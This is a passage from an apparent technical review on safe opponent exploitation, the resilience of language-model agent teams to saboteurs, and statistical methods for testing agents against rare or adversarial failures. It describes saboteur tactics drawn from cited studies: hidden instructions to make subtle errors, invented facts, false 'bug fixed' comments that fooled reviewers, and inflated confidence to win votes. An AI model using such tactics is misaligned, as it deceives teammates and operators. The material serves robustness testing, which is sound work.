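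A strategy's *exploitability* is how far its worst-case result falls below the value of the game, which is what an equilibrium strategy guarantees. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model than the one the program finds. The program finds the strategy that maximises w times the result against the model plus (1 − w) times the worst-case result. A strategy that was at least as safe and did better against the model would have a higher total, which is impossible because the program's strategy already has the highest.

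The test used two-player Texas Hold'em, with w chosen so that exploitability was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The table gives winnings in the same unit, first against the program each strategy was built to exploit, then as an average against the seven other programs in the test. A player that always folds loses 750.

| Program modelled | Best response (modelled program / others) | Restricted response (modelled program / others) | Near-equilibrium strategy (modelled program) |
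|---|---|---|---|
| S1399 | 118 / −30 | 112 / 50 | 68 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 |
| A80 | 1,048 / −318 | 293 / 11 | 41 |
| A60 | 2,170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 |

Against S1399, playing safely gave up almost none of the possible winnings. Against A60, a badly flawed program, the restricted response gave up nearly three-quarters of them but still won six times as much as the near-equilibrium strategy. As w changes, the results trace a curve, or *frontier*, between exploitation and safety. The measured curves bend sharply, so giving up a little exploitation near the best-response end makes the strategy much safer.

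A simpler compromise is to choose at random between the best response and an equilibrium strategy before each game. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) reports that restricted responses do significantly better than this mixture. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) develops the method for repeated play, with the agent rebuilding its model of the opponent as it sees more hands.

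### Safe exploitation

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, studied a stricter version of the problem. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe the aim as exploiting an opponent's errors while securing at least the value of the game in expectation. They note that existing algorithms have worked on small games, where an equilibrium strategy is usually known in advance.

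In the stag hunt, a rule this strict would prevent cooperation from starting. An agent that must always average at least 3 points a round cannot hunt stag even once, because its partner might not join. A small allowance for losses solves the problem. Suppose the agent starts with an allowance of 3 points, adds 2 after each successful stag hunt, subtracts 3 after each failed one, and hunts stag only when it has at least 3 left. Over 20 rounds, it earns 100 points with a partner that always joins and at least 57 with any other. An agent that always hunts hare earns 60.

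An adversary that cooperates first to build trust can take back only what it has given, plus the original allowance of 3 points. This protection depends on a limit on how much the agent can lose in one round. If the agent could lose 100 points in a single betrayal, it would need an allowance of 100 before it could cooperate at all.

*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) gives a related guarantee for learning agents. However long the game lasts, the learner's expected total loss relative to a chosen safe strategy is at most a constant. Its regret relative to the best fixed strategy in hindsight grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The safe strategy must explore enough, so always hunting hare does not qualify. Hindsight regret is also a poor guide when partners react to the learner's moves, as the Tit-for-Tat example showed.

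### Drawing the curve for a cooperative agent

Poker is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but some researchers have extended the idea to other kinds of games. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* lets an agent set both its confidence in a prediction and the risk it will accept if the prediction is wrong. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends restricted responses to games with several players, with a separate weight for each opponent.

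For a cooperative agent, a pool of honest partners can replace the opponent model. The agent works with a partner from the pool in a fraction w of training episodes and meets an attacker trained against it in the rest. The attacker gains whatever the team loses, so the episodes with the attacker are zero-sum even though the task is cooperative. The proof about weighted totals therefore still applies, and if training finds the true optimum, no agent with an equal or higher guaranteed return would do better with the honest pool.

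The tester can train agents at several values of w and plot each agent's mean return with honest partners against its guaranteed return. The three agents from the score comparison show what this plot would look like if their saboteur is the worst partner the threat model allows.

| Agent | Mean return with honest partners | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 8 | −20 |
| Adaptive | 7.25 | −2 |
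| Solitary | 4 | 2 |

With honest partners, the adaptive agent earns 0.75 points less than the trusting agent, but its guaranteed return is 18 points higher. The solitary agent earns a further 3.25 points less with honest partners, and its guaranteed return is only 4 points above the adaptive agent's. These differences produce the crossover points given earlier, where the adaptive agent's mean return overtakes the trusting agent's at an adversary share of 4%, and the solitary agent's overtakes the adaptive agent's at about 45%.

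An operator could also choose at random between the trusting and solitary agents before each encounter. To match the adaptive agent's guaranteed return of −2, the operator would have to use the trusting agent 18% of the time, and the mean return with honest partners would be 4.73. The adaptive agent earns 7.25 with the same guarantee because it withdraws only when its partner's work goes wrong. An agent can also fall below the curve, and the maximin policy that never learned to answer cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may be an example.

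As before, the tester should measure guaranteed returns by training new attackers against each finished agent. In some tasks, the plot will show that caution doesn't raise the guaranteed return. For example, if neither cook can make soup alone, a hostile partner can keep every agent's return at zero. All agents then have the same guaranteed return, so the best choice is the one that does best with honest partners.

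## How well do teams of language models withstand a saboteur?

Most of the agents described so far learned one game by reinforcement learning. Developers also build teams of language models, in which each copy of a model has a written role, such as programmer or tester, and the copies work together by sending each other messages. A saboteur in such a team can do its own part badly, and it can also argue, invent facts and persuade the others to abandon a correct answer.

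Two published studies reached seemingly contradictory results, but they defined a bad member very differently, and their teams settled on an answer in different ways. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* that one faulty member could more than halve a team's score. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that teams of seven still reached good answers when six members were malicious.

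### Team structure and spare members

Huang and colleagues tested six existing team designs with two to five members each. In a linear team, work passes in one direction, for example from analyst to coder to tester. Members of a flat team exchange messages as equals. A hierarchical team has a senior member who directs or judges the others, such as a judge who decides between two debaters. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate, and 80 judgements about which of two chatbot answers was better.

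In each test, one member was faulty and the others did not know it. For hidden sabotage, a language model rewrote the member's role description so that the member would deliberately make hard-to-notice errors. For inserted errors, the member stayed honest, but a program intercepted its messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The table gives average scores for teams running on GPT-4o. The last column averages the loss over both kinds of fault and two models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5.

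| Structure | No fault | Hidden sabotage | Inserted errors | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 23.7 |
| Flat | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 5.5 |

The losses are points on a scale of 0 to 100, although Huang and colleagues print them as percentages. A single honest GPT-4o agent scored 60.5 on the same tasks. Under hidden sabotage, only the hierarchical teams still matched that score, so the operator of a linear or flat team would have done better with the single agent.

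The researchers attribute the difference to the senior member, who sees several versions of the answer. But this also requires more than one member to work on the same problem. The debate team had a second debater, while the linear teams had only one coder, so spare members may explain much of the difference. A smaller test, using GPT-3.5 and the arithmetic questions, compared two teams of four, one with a leader and three workers and the other with four equals. The team with a leader lost 6 points to hidden sabotage and 8 to inserted errors, while the team of equals lost 8 and 12. With 50 questions, the teams' losses differed by one question for sabotage and two for inserted errors.

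A saboteur can also do a lot of damage in a senior role. In the main experiments, the faulty member of a hierarchical team was always a debater or a solver, so the average loss of 5.5 points doesn't measure the effect of a hostile judge or planner. In a follow-up on the arithmetic questions, one hierarchical team got 16% right when only its solver was a saboteur, 14% when its solver and critic both were, and 2% (a single question) when its solver and planner both were.

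Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, did not find that layers of supervision were always safest. They built teams from GPT-4o-mini and gave each structure 100 questions from each of six sets, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and short biographies. In one structure, members of equal rank discussed the question and voted. In another, a coordinator handed out the work and a checker reviewed it. The layered teams had an analyst at the top, solvers in the middle and a checker at the bottom. One member, chosen at random, followed hidden instructions to mislead the others while seeming helpful.

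The instructions came in four versions. The table gives the average loss of accuracy over the six sets, in percentage points.

| Saboteur's strategy | Equals who vote | Coordinator | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for a plausible but inferior solution | 8.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Present invented facts as common knowledge | 18.8 | 9.3 | 12.2 |
| Steer the team towards a different question | 11.7 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
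| Delay the work with needless checks | 1.3 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

Each score has a margin of error of roughly 2 to 5 points, so small differences mean little. Some of the large differences depend on the task. When a saboteur changed the question on school mathematics problems, the layered team's accuracy fell 25 points, from 94% to 69%, while accuracy in the team of equals fell only 7 points. Xie and colleagues write that the layered teams kept a high accuracy on these problems under every attack, which is hard to reconcile with the drop to 69%.

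### Harm that an average accuracy misses

The delaying saboteur raised costs, which the table doesn't show. On general-knowledge questions, the equals used about 10,900 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question instead of 6,500, an increase of 68%. Model providers usually charge by the token, so the operator would pay more for answers of the same quality.

Averaging over tasks or faults hides other losses. Across all the structures that Huang and colleagues tested, the faulty member lowered performance by 22.6 points in programming but only 4.7 in translation. The linear teams' average loss of 23.7 points combines losses of about 17 points with GPT-3.5 and a loss of 37 points when a GPT-4o saboteur hid its errors. The 37-point loss is the relevant figure for an operator worried about deliberate attacks.

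### Compromise and checking

In some teams, a saboteur made almost no difference. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) used two exercises from research on human teams. Team members imagine a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht and rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival. The score is the total distance between the team's ranking and an expert ranking. The teams consisted of copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, copies of GPT-4o-mini or a mixture of the two. The members talked for four rounds, ranked the items again and took a majority vote.

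The saboteur received the worst possible ranking and an instruction to make the team's result worse. The other models had only their general knowledge. In both exercises and at every team size, the saboteur raised the team's error very little, although the yacht exercise had only three runs per condition.

The same kind of team also made poor use of its experts. When one of the four members knew how useful each item was, and the others knew which member was the expert, the team's error was still 59% higher than the expert's in the yacht exercise and 82% higher in the Moon exercise. In the transcripts, non-experts often proposed a compromise between the expert's view and their own. In the Moon exercise, teams that did this more fell further short of the expert.

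Compromise can reduce the influence of both a saboteur and an expert, especially in a larger team. Suppose an item belongs in 3rd place and three ordinary members put it 5th. If they average their rankings with that of a saboteur who puts it 15th, it ends up at 7.5, an error of 4.5 places. If an expert who correctly puts it 3rd replaces the saboteur, it ends up at 4.5, an error of 1.5. With seven ordinary members instead of three, the error is 3.25 with the saboteur and 1.75 with the expert.

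Pappu and colleagues only hypothesize that compromise defeated the saboteur. They measured compromise in conversations with an expert and did not test its role against the saboteur. Their saboteur pushed a ranking that was wrong from top to bottom, which is easy to outvote. A saboteur that argued for a few plausible but harmful changes might have won more support.

Compromise also requires an answer that can lie halfway between two views. A ranking can, but a program with one wrong line may fail. Teams that write code can protect themselves in another way, by running it. One of the linear teams used a compiler, which catches code that breaks the rules of the programming language. The team's score fell only from 76.2 to 75.6 when Huang and colleagues inserted errors of that kind, but it fell to 40.9 when they inserted errors of logic, which a compiler cannot catch.

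Language models that review code can also be too trusting. In one of the paper's examples, the reviewing agents noticed a bug but accepted the same faulty code once it included a comment saying the bug had been fixed. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six of their teams.

To counter the sabotage, the researchers told every member to challenge doubtful work and added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. Together, these measures raised the programming score of the team with the compiler under hidden sabotage from 43.3 to 75.0, almost the 76.2 it reached without a saboteur.

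### A saboteur or just a weak member?

To find out whether malice matters, a test must compare a saboteur with an honest member that fails about as often. Xie et al. and Pappu et al. compared their saboteurs only with teams with no bad member, so their results cannot show how much of the harm came from intent.

The study with six malicious members out of seven has the opposite gap, because the six were low-skill partners rather than hostile ones. The honest member ran on GPT-4o-mini, while the "malicious" ones ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, with ordinary instructions to be a helpful assistant. Zheng and colleagues also chose the ten questions for each task so that the stronger model would do well and the weaker one badly.

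On the mathematics questions, the group's answer was right seven to nine times out of ten, depending on which members could talk to each other. But many of the members' individual answers were right before any discussion. Even in the network where they started out worst, they averaged 63% correct. The six weak members must therefore have been right at least 57% of the time, even if the strong member never made a mistake, and six saboteurs would not have supplied those correct answers.

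The other main task tested whether the group would respond sensibly to harmless requests that sound dangerous. The group's best result was nine out of ten, when the strong member was at the centre of a star-shaped network, and its worst was one out of ten, when a weak member was at the centre.

Zheng and colleagues point out that their teams often exceeded a classical limit from distributed computing, which allows fewer than a third of the members to be faulty. That limit applies to a guarantee that holds whatever the faulty members do, so doing well with six honest but weaker models does not break it.

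The proposed defence would also be risky with a real adversary. Each member reports how confident it is, and the group adopts the answer with the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties. If six honest members report 0.95 for the right answer and a lone saboteur reports 1.00 for a wrong one, the group picks the wrong one. Another version estimates confidence from the model's internal activity, and groups using it answered every question correctly. This estimate would be harder to fake, but the operator would need access to the internals of every partner's model.

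The two kinds of fault in Huang and colleagues' experiments come closer to the right comparison. With GPT-3.5, hidden sabotage lowered performance by 11.4 points on average and inserted errors lowered it by 12.1. With GPT-4o, the drops were 18.2 points for hidden sabotage and 11.3 for inserted errors. GPT-3.5 wrote the inserted errors in both cases, so only the saboteur had become more capable, and the results don't show that deliberate sabotage becomes the greater danger as models improve. The error rates also differed. A GPT-3.5 saboteur asked to get 20% of its lines wrong averaged 1.6%. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of which errors were made from the effect of how many there were.

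Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, come closest to testing faults and attacks on the same tasks. They designed a "self-healing" team in which each member has a checker that reviews whether other members' work meets the requirements of their roles. If a member stops responding or keeps failing the review, the system replaces it. The teams ran on GPT-4.1 mini and had to write 21 desktop programs and 20 web applications. In one condition, the researchers scrambled some of the messages by shuffling, deleting or replacing words. In another, an attacker altered the messages to mislead the team. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

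| Team and task | Undisturbed | Scrambled messages | Malicious messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges and inspector, desktop | 68.1 | 47.4 | 4.4 |
| Self-healing, desktop | 75.3 | 67.9 | 52.1 |
| Challenges and inspector, web | 45.3 | 14.0 | 4.1 |
| Self-healing, web | 59.7 | 54.1 | 44.4 |

The malicious messages did more damage in every row and were harder to spot. On the desktop tasks, the share of affected members that the team identified fell from 86% to 46% with the inspector and from 82% to 56% with self-healing. The inspector was of little use to teams writing whole applications, although it had rescued a team writing short functions in the earlier study.

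This is the best evidence here that a defence against faults may fail against an attack. However, malicious and scrambled messages may have spoiled different amounts of work. The pattern also did not hold when the researchers altered the members' role instructions in the web tasks, where the team with the inspector completed 12.5% with scrambled text and 15.1% with malicious text. Scrambled text also resembles a broken connection more than an incompetent colleague, whose mistakes usually look reasonable. Lee and colleagues assume that the checkers keep working, so their results do not cover a saboteur acting as a checker.

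### Why the findings seem to conflict

| Study | Bad member | How the team settles on an answer | Comparison with an honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Hides errors on purpose, or has errors inserted | A tester, judge or other final member | Yes, but at different error rates |
| Xie and colleagues | Follows hidden instructions to mislead | Vote, coordinator or layers | No |
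| Zheng and colleagues | Weaker model with no hostile instructions | Consensus across a network | Weak members only |
| Pappu and colleagues | Argues for the worst ranking | Discussion, then majority vote | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Malicious text in instructions or messages | Peer review and replacement | Scrambled text only |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the tasks they used. The teams that held up best either had a member with the correct answer who could persuade the others, or were producing a ranking in which one bad opinion had little effect. Most of the teams that collapsed were passing work down a chain or building software, where a hidden error can ruin everything that depends on it.

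Letting more members see each message can help either the saboteur or the team. When everyone heard everything, invented facts lowered the scores of Xie and colleagues' teams by 19 points, twice as much as when members communicated through a coordinator. In Zheng and colleagues' test with harmless requests, the group got eight out of ten right when all the members could talk to each other, but two out of ten when they were connected in a chain. This is probably because open discussion spreads whatever the most convincing member says. That member was often the saboteur in the first study and was the only strong model in the second.

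None of the hostile members was trained against the team it attacked. A language model following a fixed instruction can answer objections as they come up, but it hasn't learned which strategy hurts that team most. The trivia assistant that learned when to lie had, to some extent, been trained this way. The measured scores are therefore only upper limits on the performance these teams could guarantee.

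### Older models and newer tests

The sabotage results come mainly from tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini, all of which newer models have superseded. Pappu and colleagues used stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but only to study how teams treat experts, and those models are no longer the latest either.

It is hard to say whether these results would be better or worse today, because better models help both saboteurs and their teammates. Hidden sabotage did more harm with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5. But when Lee and colleagues gave only the checkers a stronger model, completion of the desktop tasks with scrambled messages rose from 67.9% to 79.1% with o4-mini and to 85.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. They did not report the same comparison for malicious messages, which would have been more useful here.

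Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of teams of language models, including newer tests such as GAMBIT, a benchmark for how well such teams withstand adversaries. They examined 44 evaluations in detail. In 21 of these, the failure could also have happened to an agent working alone, but only six compared the team with a single agent. The other 15 cannot show whether working in a team made the failure more or less likely. Thirteen evaluations calculated an "attack success rate", but they counted different events, so their rates may not be comparable.

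Membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 evaluations, and the other two allowed only limited additions. Yang and colleagues warn that a claim about the share of malicious members a team can tolerate is incomplete unless the system controls who may join. In a team of seven that decides by majority vote, the other six members can outvote one saboteur, but if the saboteur can bring in seven copies of itself, it has eight of the 14 votes.

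## What can a finite test certify, and what should it report?

Suppose 1% of the partners an agent will meet are adversarial, and a tester draws 100 partners at random. The chance that the sample contains no adversary is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A tester who draws such a sample can't learn from the agent's score how it handles adversaries, however carefully they measure the score.

### What a clean record rules out

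*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors. If the first 100 patients come to no harm, that suggests the risk is low, but not that it is zero. A common approximation, the *rule of three*, puts the upper limit of the risk at 3/n after n independent trials without an event, with 95% confidence. The hospital's risk could therefore be as high as 3%.

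For an agent with no failures in 300 random encounters, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. But if 1% of partners are adversarial, an agent that fails with every one of them and never with anyone else has a failure rate of 1%. An agent that fails with half of them has a rate of 0.5%, and has a 22% chance of completing 300 random encounters without a failure.

When some encounters do fail, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is valid for any number of failures and any sample size. One failure in 300 encounters gives an upper limit of 1.6% on the failure rate, and three give 2.6%. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this interval to decide whether to accept a control policy from a supplier who keeps its workings secret. It counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. If only safety violations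 counted, a policy could avoid them all by ending each episode at once, and an agent could do the same by refusing every partner.

The interval requires independent episodes, so GS and colleagues restart the simulator with new random conditions for each episode. Their certificates also cover only the levels of sensor and action noise they tested. If a test included no saboteurs, its certificate doesn't cover them.

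Average returns are uncertain too. GS and colleagues use a standard lower limit on the mean that assumes only that returns stay within a known range. If that range is 30 points wide, as in the earlier comparison of three agents, the limit after 300 encounters is 2.1 points below the measured mean. That margin is larger than the 0.75-point difference between the trusting and adaptive agents with honest partners. A tester could get a tighter limit by assuming more about how returns vary, or by running both agents with the same partners and analysing the differences.

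### Testing each kind of partner separately

Because the tester chooses the test partners, it is better to measure the agent with each kind separately than to sample partners at random. The results can then be combined for any adversary share p by weighting the honest result by 1 − p and the adversarial result by p. For example, if an agent fails in 3 of 150 encounters with honest partners (2%) and 60 of 150 with adversarial ones (40%), its overall failure rate is about 2.4% when 1% of partners are adversarial and 5.8% when 10% are. A random sample of 300 partners at p = 1% would contain about three adversaries, too few to estimate the 40% failure rate.

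Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) applies it to human ratings of AI output. Some groups of items can receive far more than their share of the ratings, as long as each group's average is weighted by its real size. Honest partners should be stratified too, with separate results for skilled and low-skill ones, because their mix will also vary between workplaces.

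How many encounters each group should get depends on what the tester wants to know. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models, uses a classical rule that makes the overall average as precise as possible for a fixed budget:

sample size ∝ group's share × standard deviation / √(cost per trial)

Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 2 with honest partners and 10 with adversarial ones, and every encounter takes the same effort to run. At p = 1%, the rule assigns only 14 of 300 encounters to adversaries, because such rare partners hardly affect the average. A tester who doesn't know p and wants to limit the error at the value of p where the estimate is least precise would assign them about 288. An even split is a reasonable compromise, and it leaves enough encounters to study each group on its own.

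Reweighting assumes that the agent treats a given partner the same way whatever the adversary share p. This is true if the agent is frozen and the tester clears its memory between encounters. An agent that remembers earlier partners may become more suspicious where saboteurs are common, and its return with honest partners will then depend on p. In that case, the tester would have to run whole sequences of encounters at several values of p.

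### More episodes are not more partners

Running more episodes with the same partners gives more precise estimates for those partners but no information about others. If one kind of partner makes up 10% of the population, a random pool of ten partners has a 35% chance of missing it, and more episodes with that pool will not test the agent against that kind.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analyses the same problem in tests of language models, where a tester can ask the same question repeatedly or ask several related questions. For a test with N partners and K episodes each, the standard error of the mean is

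√[ (B² + W² / K) / N ]

B is the standard deviation between partners' true means, and W is the standard deviation between episodes with the same partner. More episodes per partner reduce only the term containing W. The table uses B = 10 and W = 20.

| Partners | Episodes with each | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
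| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.2 |

With ten partners, the error cannot fall below 3.2. A tester who treated the 1,000 episodes in the third row as independent would report an error of about 0.7, less than a quarter of the true figure. Miller found a similar gap on a reading test in which many questions share a passage. The standard error was 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages and 0.44 without.

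A few unusual people can dominate a result even when a study has many participants. *The Convention Gap* (2026) compares how often people failed when playing with two AI partners. Two of the 182 participants accounted for 73% of the variance in the estimated difference, and the effective number of independent participants was only 2.9.

Trained attackers raise the same concern. Fifty attackers from one training method may all have learned the same trick, so they provide much less evidence than fifty attackers with different origins. A tester should therefore report the number of episodes, the number of partners, and the number of methods that produced those partners.

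### Tail scores need more data than means

CVaR is the mean return over a stated fraction of the worst encounters, so an estimate of it uses only part of the data. In a random sample of 300 encounters, the worst 5% is 15 encounters and the worst 1% is three.

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which the return is 0 with probability 4%, 0.5 with probability 8% and 1 otherwise. The worst 10% of returns consists of all the zeros and some of the 0.5s, and its average, the CVaR, is 0.3. In 100 encounters, a tester could easily see two zeros or six by chance, instead of the expected four. With the expected eight 0.5s, the estimated CVaR is 0.4 if there are two zeros and 0.2 if there are six, while the mean only moves from 0.94 to 0.90.

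The formula for CVaR divides the average shortfall below the edge of the tail by α, the size of the tail, so an error in that average is multiplied by ten at α = 10% and by a hundred at α = 1%. *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (2023) concludes that the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to α. It also cites an estimate that an investor would need about 14 years of data to get within 10% of the CVaR of the best portfolio of 100 stocks.

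Testing by partner type helps here too, because the tester can focus on the types that produce encounters in the tail. The trusting agent's worst 10% of encounters included none with skilled partners, so more encounters with them would hardly improve the estimate. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* develops this idea into a method that allocates samples by their effect on the tail.

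### Searching for rare failures

Some failures are so rare that even a very large random test will miss them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester choosing starting positions at random would need more episodes than the training had used.

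Uesato and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict which starting positions would cause a fall. The final agent fell too rarely to provide examples, so they trained the network on records of earlier versions, which fell more often. To search for a failure, they drew many starting positions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. The median search found a fall after 33 episodes. In a driving simulator, the method cut the median number of episodes needed to find a crash from 1,000 to five.

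A failure found this way does not show how common such failures are, because the search deliberately favours dangerous cases. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. If a kind of starting position makes up 0.1% of real episodes but 10% of the tester's, each failure from that position counts as one hundredth of a failure. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues estimated the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, from 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

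The better estimates also helped them choose between agents. They compared 50 versions of the humanoid, but 36 never fell during a random test, so it could not rank those 36. Choosing with the guided test was more than three times as reliable.

The method assumes that an agent's earlier versions fail in ways related to the final version's failures. A simpler search, which repeated situations that had caused failures in training, found no failures for one humanoid agent, even though that agent could still fall. Attackers trained against an earlier version may also be a useful starting point for a search, but results from the retrained runner show that they cannot replace attackers trained against the final version.

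In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) used reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of events that would bring two aircraft dangerously close despite a collision avoidance system. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure.

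*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) compares the agents' estimates of future reward. Agents that share a reward should estimate similar returns from the same situation, so if one estimates 100 and another estimates 20, they may be about to miscoordinate. The method runs only the starting positions where the estimates differ by more than a set amount, and in most configurations it exposed more failures than random or evolutionary search. It needs every agent's internal estimates, which a tester will rarely have for an agent built by a stranger, and it looks for accidental failures rather than sabotage.

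*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model produces a rare output. The method alters a copy of the model to produce that output more often, samples from the copy, and uses importance sampling to recover the original model's rate. The paper tests this on more than 300 events whose true probabilities could be checked, some with a probability of one in a billion. For a typical event rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated runs using 128 samples of the smaller model gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This is imprecise, but the same number of ordinary samples would almost always have contained no such event.

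The main risk is that the altered copy often produces one kind of failure but rarely or never produces another that the original model also produces, which can make the estimate far too low. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without building a second one. They periodically shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event.

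All these estimates depend on knowing how often each situation arises, and a saboteur can change that. Suppose an agent freezes in a situation that arises by accident in one episode in a million. That rate is correct for accidents, but a partner that can create the situation at will can make the agent freeze in every episode. When a partner may be adversarial, finding the failure matters more than estimating how often it would happen by accident.

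### When safe and unsafe agents leave the same record

More data of the same kind may never reveal whether an agent is safe. Sun and Wang, whose learner protects a team without identifying its compromised members, prove this for a setting in which a hidden coalition overwrites its members' planned actions. Let V be the security value (the best possible guaranteed return), G the tested policy's own guaranteed return, and m its expected return under the attack that actually took place. Then

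V − G = (V − m) + (m − G)

The left side is the *security regret*, which measures how far the policy's guarantee falls short of the best possible one. The first term on the right is the *return regret*, which a tester can estimate from observed returns if V is known. The second is the *response gap*, which measures how much further a different attack could have lowered the return. A mild attack makes the return regret small and the response gap large.

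The two one-step tasks in Sun and Wang's proof, mentioned earlier, show how large that gap can be. The labels here are invented. An honest agent goes left or right, and then a compromised partner chooses to spare or strike. The planner also assigns the partner an action, but this has no effect because the partner always replaces it. The table gives the team's return.

| Honest agent | Partner spares | Partner strikes, task A | Partner strikes, task B |
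|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Left is safe in task A and right is safe in task B, so the security value is 1 in both. Now suppose the partner spares the team every time. In 1,000 episodes, the team earns 1,000 points in either task, whatever the honest agent does. For an agent that always goes left, the figures per episode are:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed return | 1 | 1 |
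| Guaranteed return | 1 | 0 |
| Return regret | 0 | 0 |
| Response gap | 0 | 1 |
| Security regret | 0 | 1 |

The agent is completely safe in task A and completely exposed in task B, but the two records are identical. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. An agent that goes left 70% of the time guarantees 0.7 in task A and 0.3 in task B, so its security regrets are 0.3 and 0.7. The two regrets always add up to 1, so the larger is at least 0.5, which is the minimum shortfall given earlier.

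After 1,000 episodes, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate in this example. That bound holds only if the partner keeps behaving as it has so far, so it doesn't cover a partner that later attacks.

The model differs from most ad hoc teamwork. A central planner chooses every member's intended action, whereas ad hoc partners choose their own. The coalition also has the same members throughout, so the model does not cover an attacker that takes over new members between episodes. The planner never sees which actions the compromised members took, while a robot can often watch its partner. These differences limit how far Sun and Wang's learning method applies, but the basic problem with the two tasks remains, because even an honest agent that saw its partner's every action could watch it spare the team 1,000 times and learn nothing about a strike.

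The tester needs to control the attacker. With a frozen copy of the agent and a partner that attacks on command, a single episode would settle the example, because the agent that always goes left earns 1 in task A and 0 in task B. Sun and Wang likewise point out that the response gap disappears if the observed attacks are the worst possible ones. In longer tasks, the tester can't try every attack and has to search for harmful ones, so part of the gap may remain.

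The copy must also be tested on the right task. A simulator built only from the 1,000 recorded episodes would contain no information about strikes, so its designer would have to guess whether to build task A or task B. Attacking the agent in that simulator would show only how it performs on the guessed task. The tester needs independent knowledge of the task, or a safe way to try harmful actions on the real system.

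### A protocol for testing with adversarial partners

The following steps combine methods and findings from several fields. They are not an established standard, and the studies they draw on did not test them together.

1. State the threat model before the test. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, a framework for testing teams of language models, specify what each attacker knows, its budget, how long it persists, how many agents it controls, when it acts and what counts as success. What the attacker sees can decide the result. Suppose a team earns 1 if the honest agent and the attacker choose different options out of two, and 0 if they match. An attacker that sees the agent's choice first can always hold the team to 0, but an agent that chooses at random guarantees 0.5 if the attacker can't see its choice. The tester should also name the group's goal and the members whose payoffs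 count.

2. Freeze the agent. Record its version and settings, and state whether it keeps any memory between encounters. If the developer changes the agent after seeing the results, train new attackers and repeat the test.

3. Score the agent separately with skilled, low-skill and adversarial partners. Use many partners of each kind, from several sources, and calculate the margins of error from the number of partners. Include low-skill partners that fail about as often as the saboteurs, to separate the effect of intent from that of frequent failure. Where it is affordable, estimate the best response to each partner to identify encounters that no agent could have won.

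4. Train attackers against the frozen agent with a stated budget. Report the training methods, the number of random seeds, the amount of practice and the access each attacker had, and give every tested agent the same budget. Run the simpler random, scripted and reused partners as well, since a trained attacker that does less harm than these has not learned enough. If 20 attackers from one method all fail to push the return below a chosen limit, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 14% of attackers from that method would succeed. This gives no such limit for attackers from a different method.

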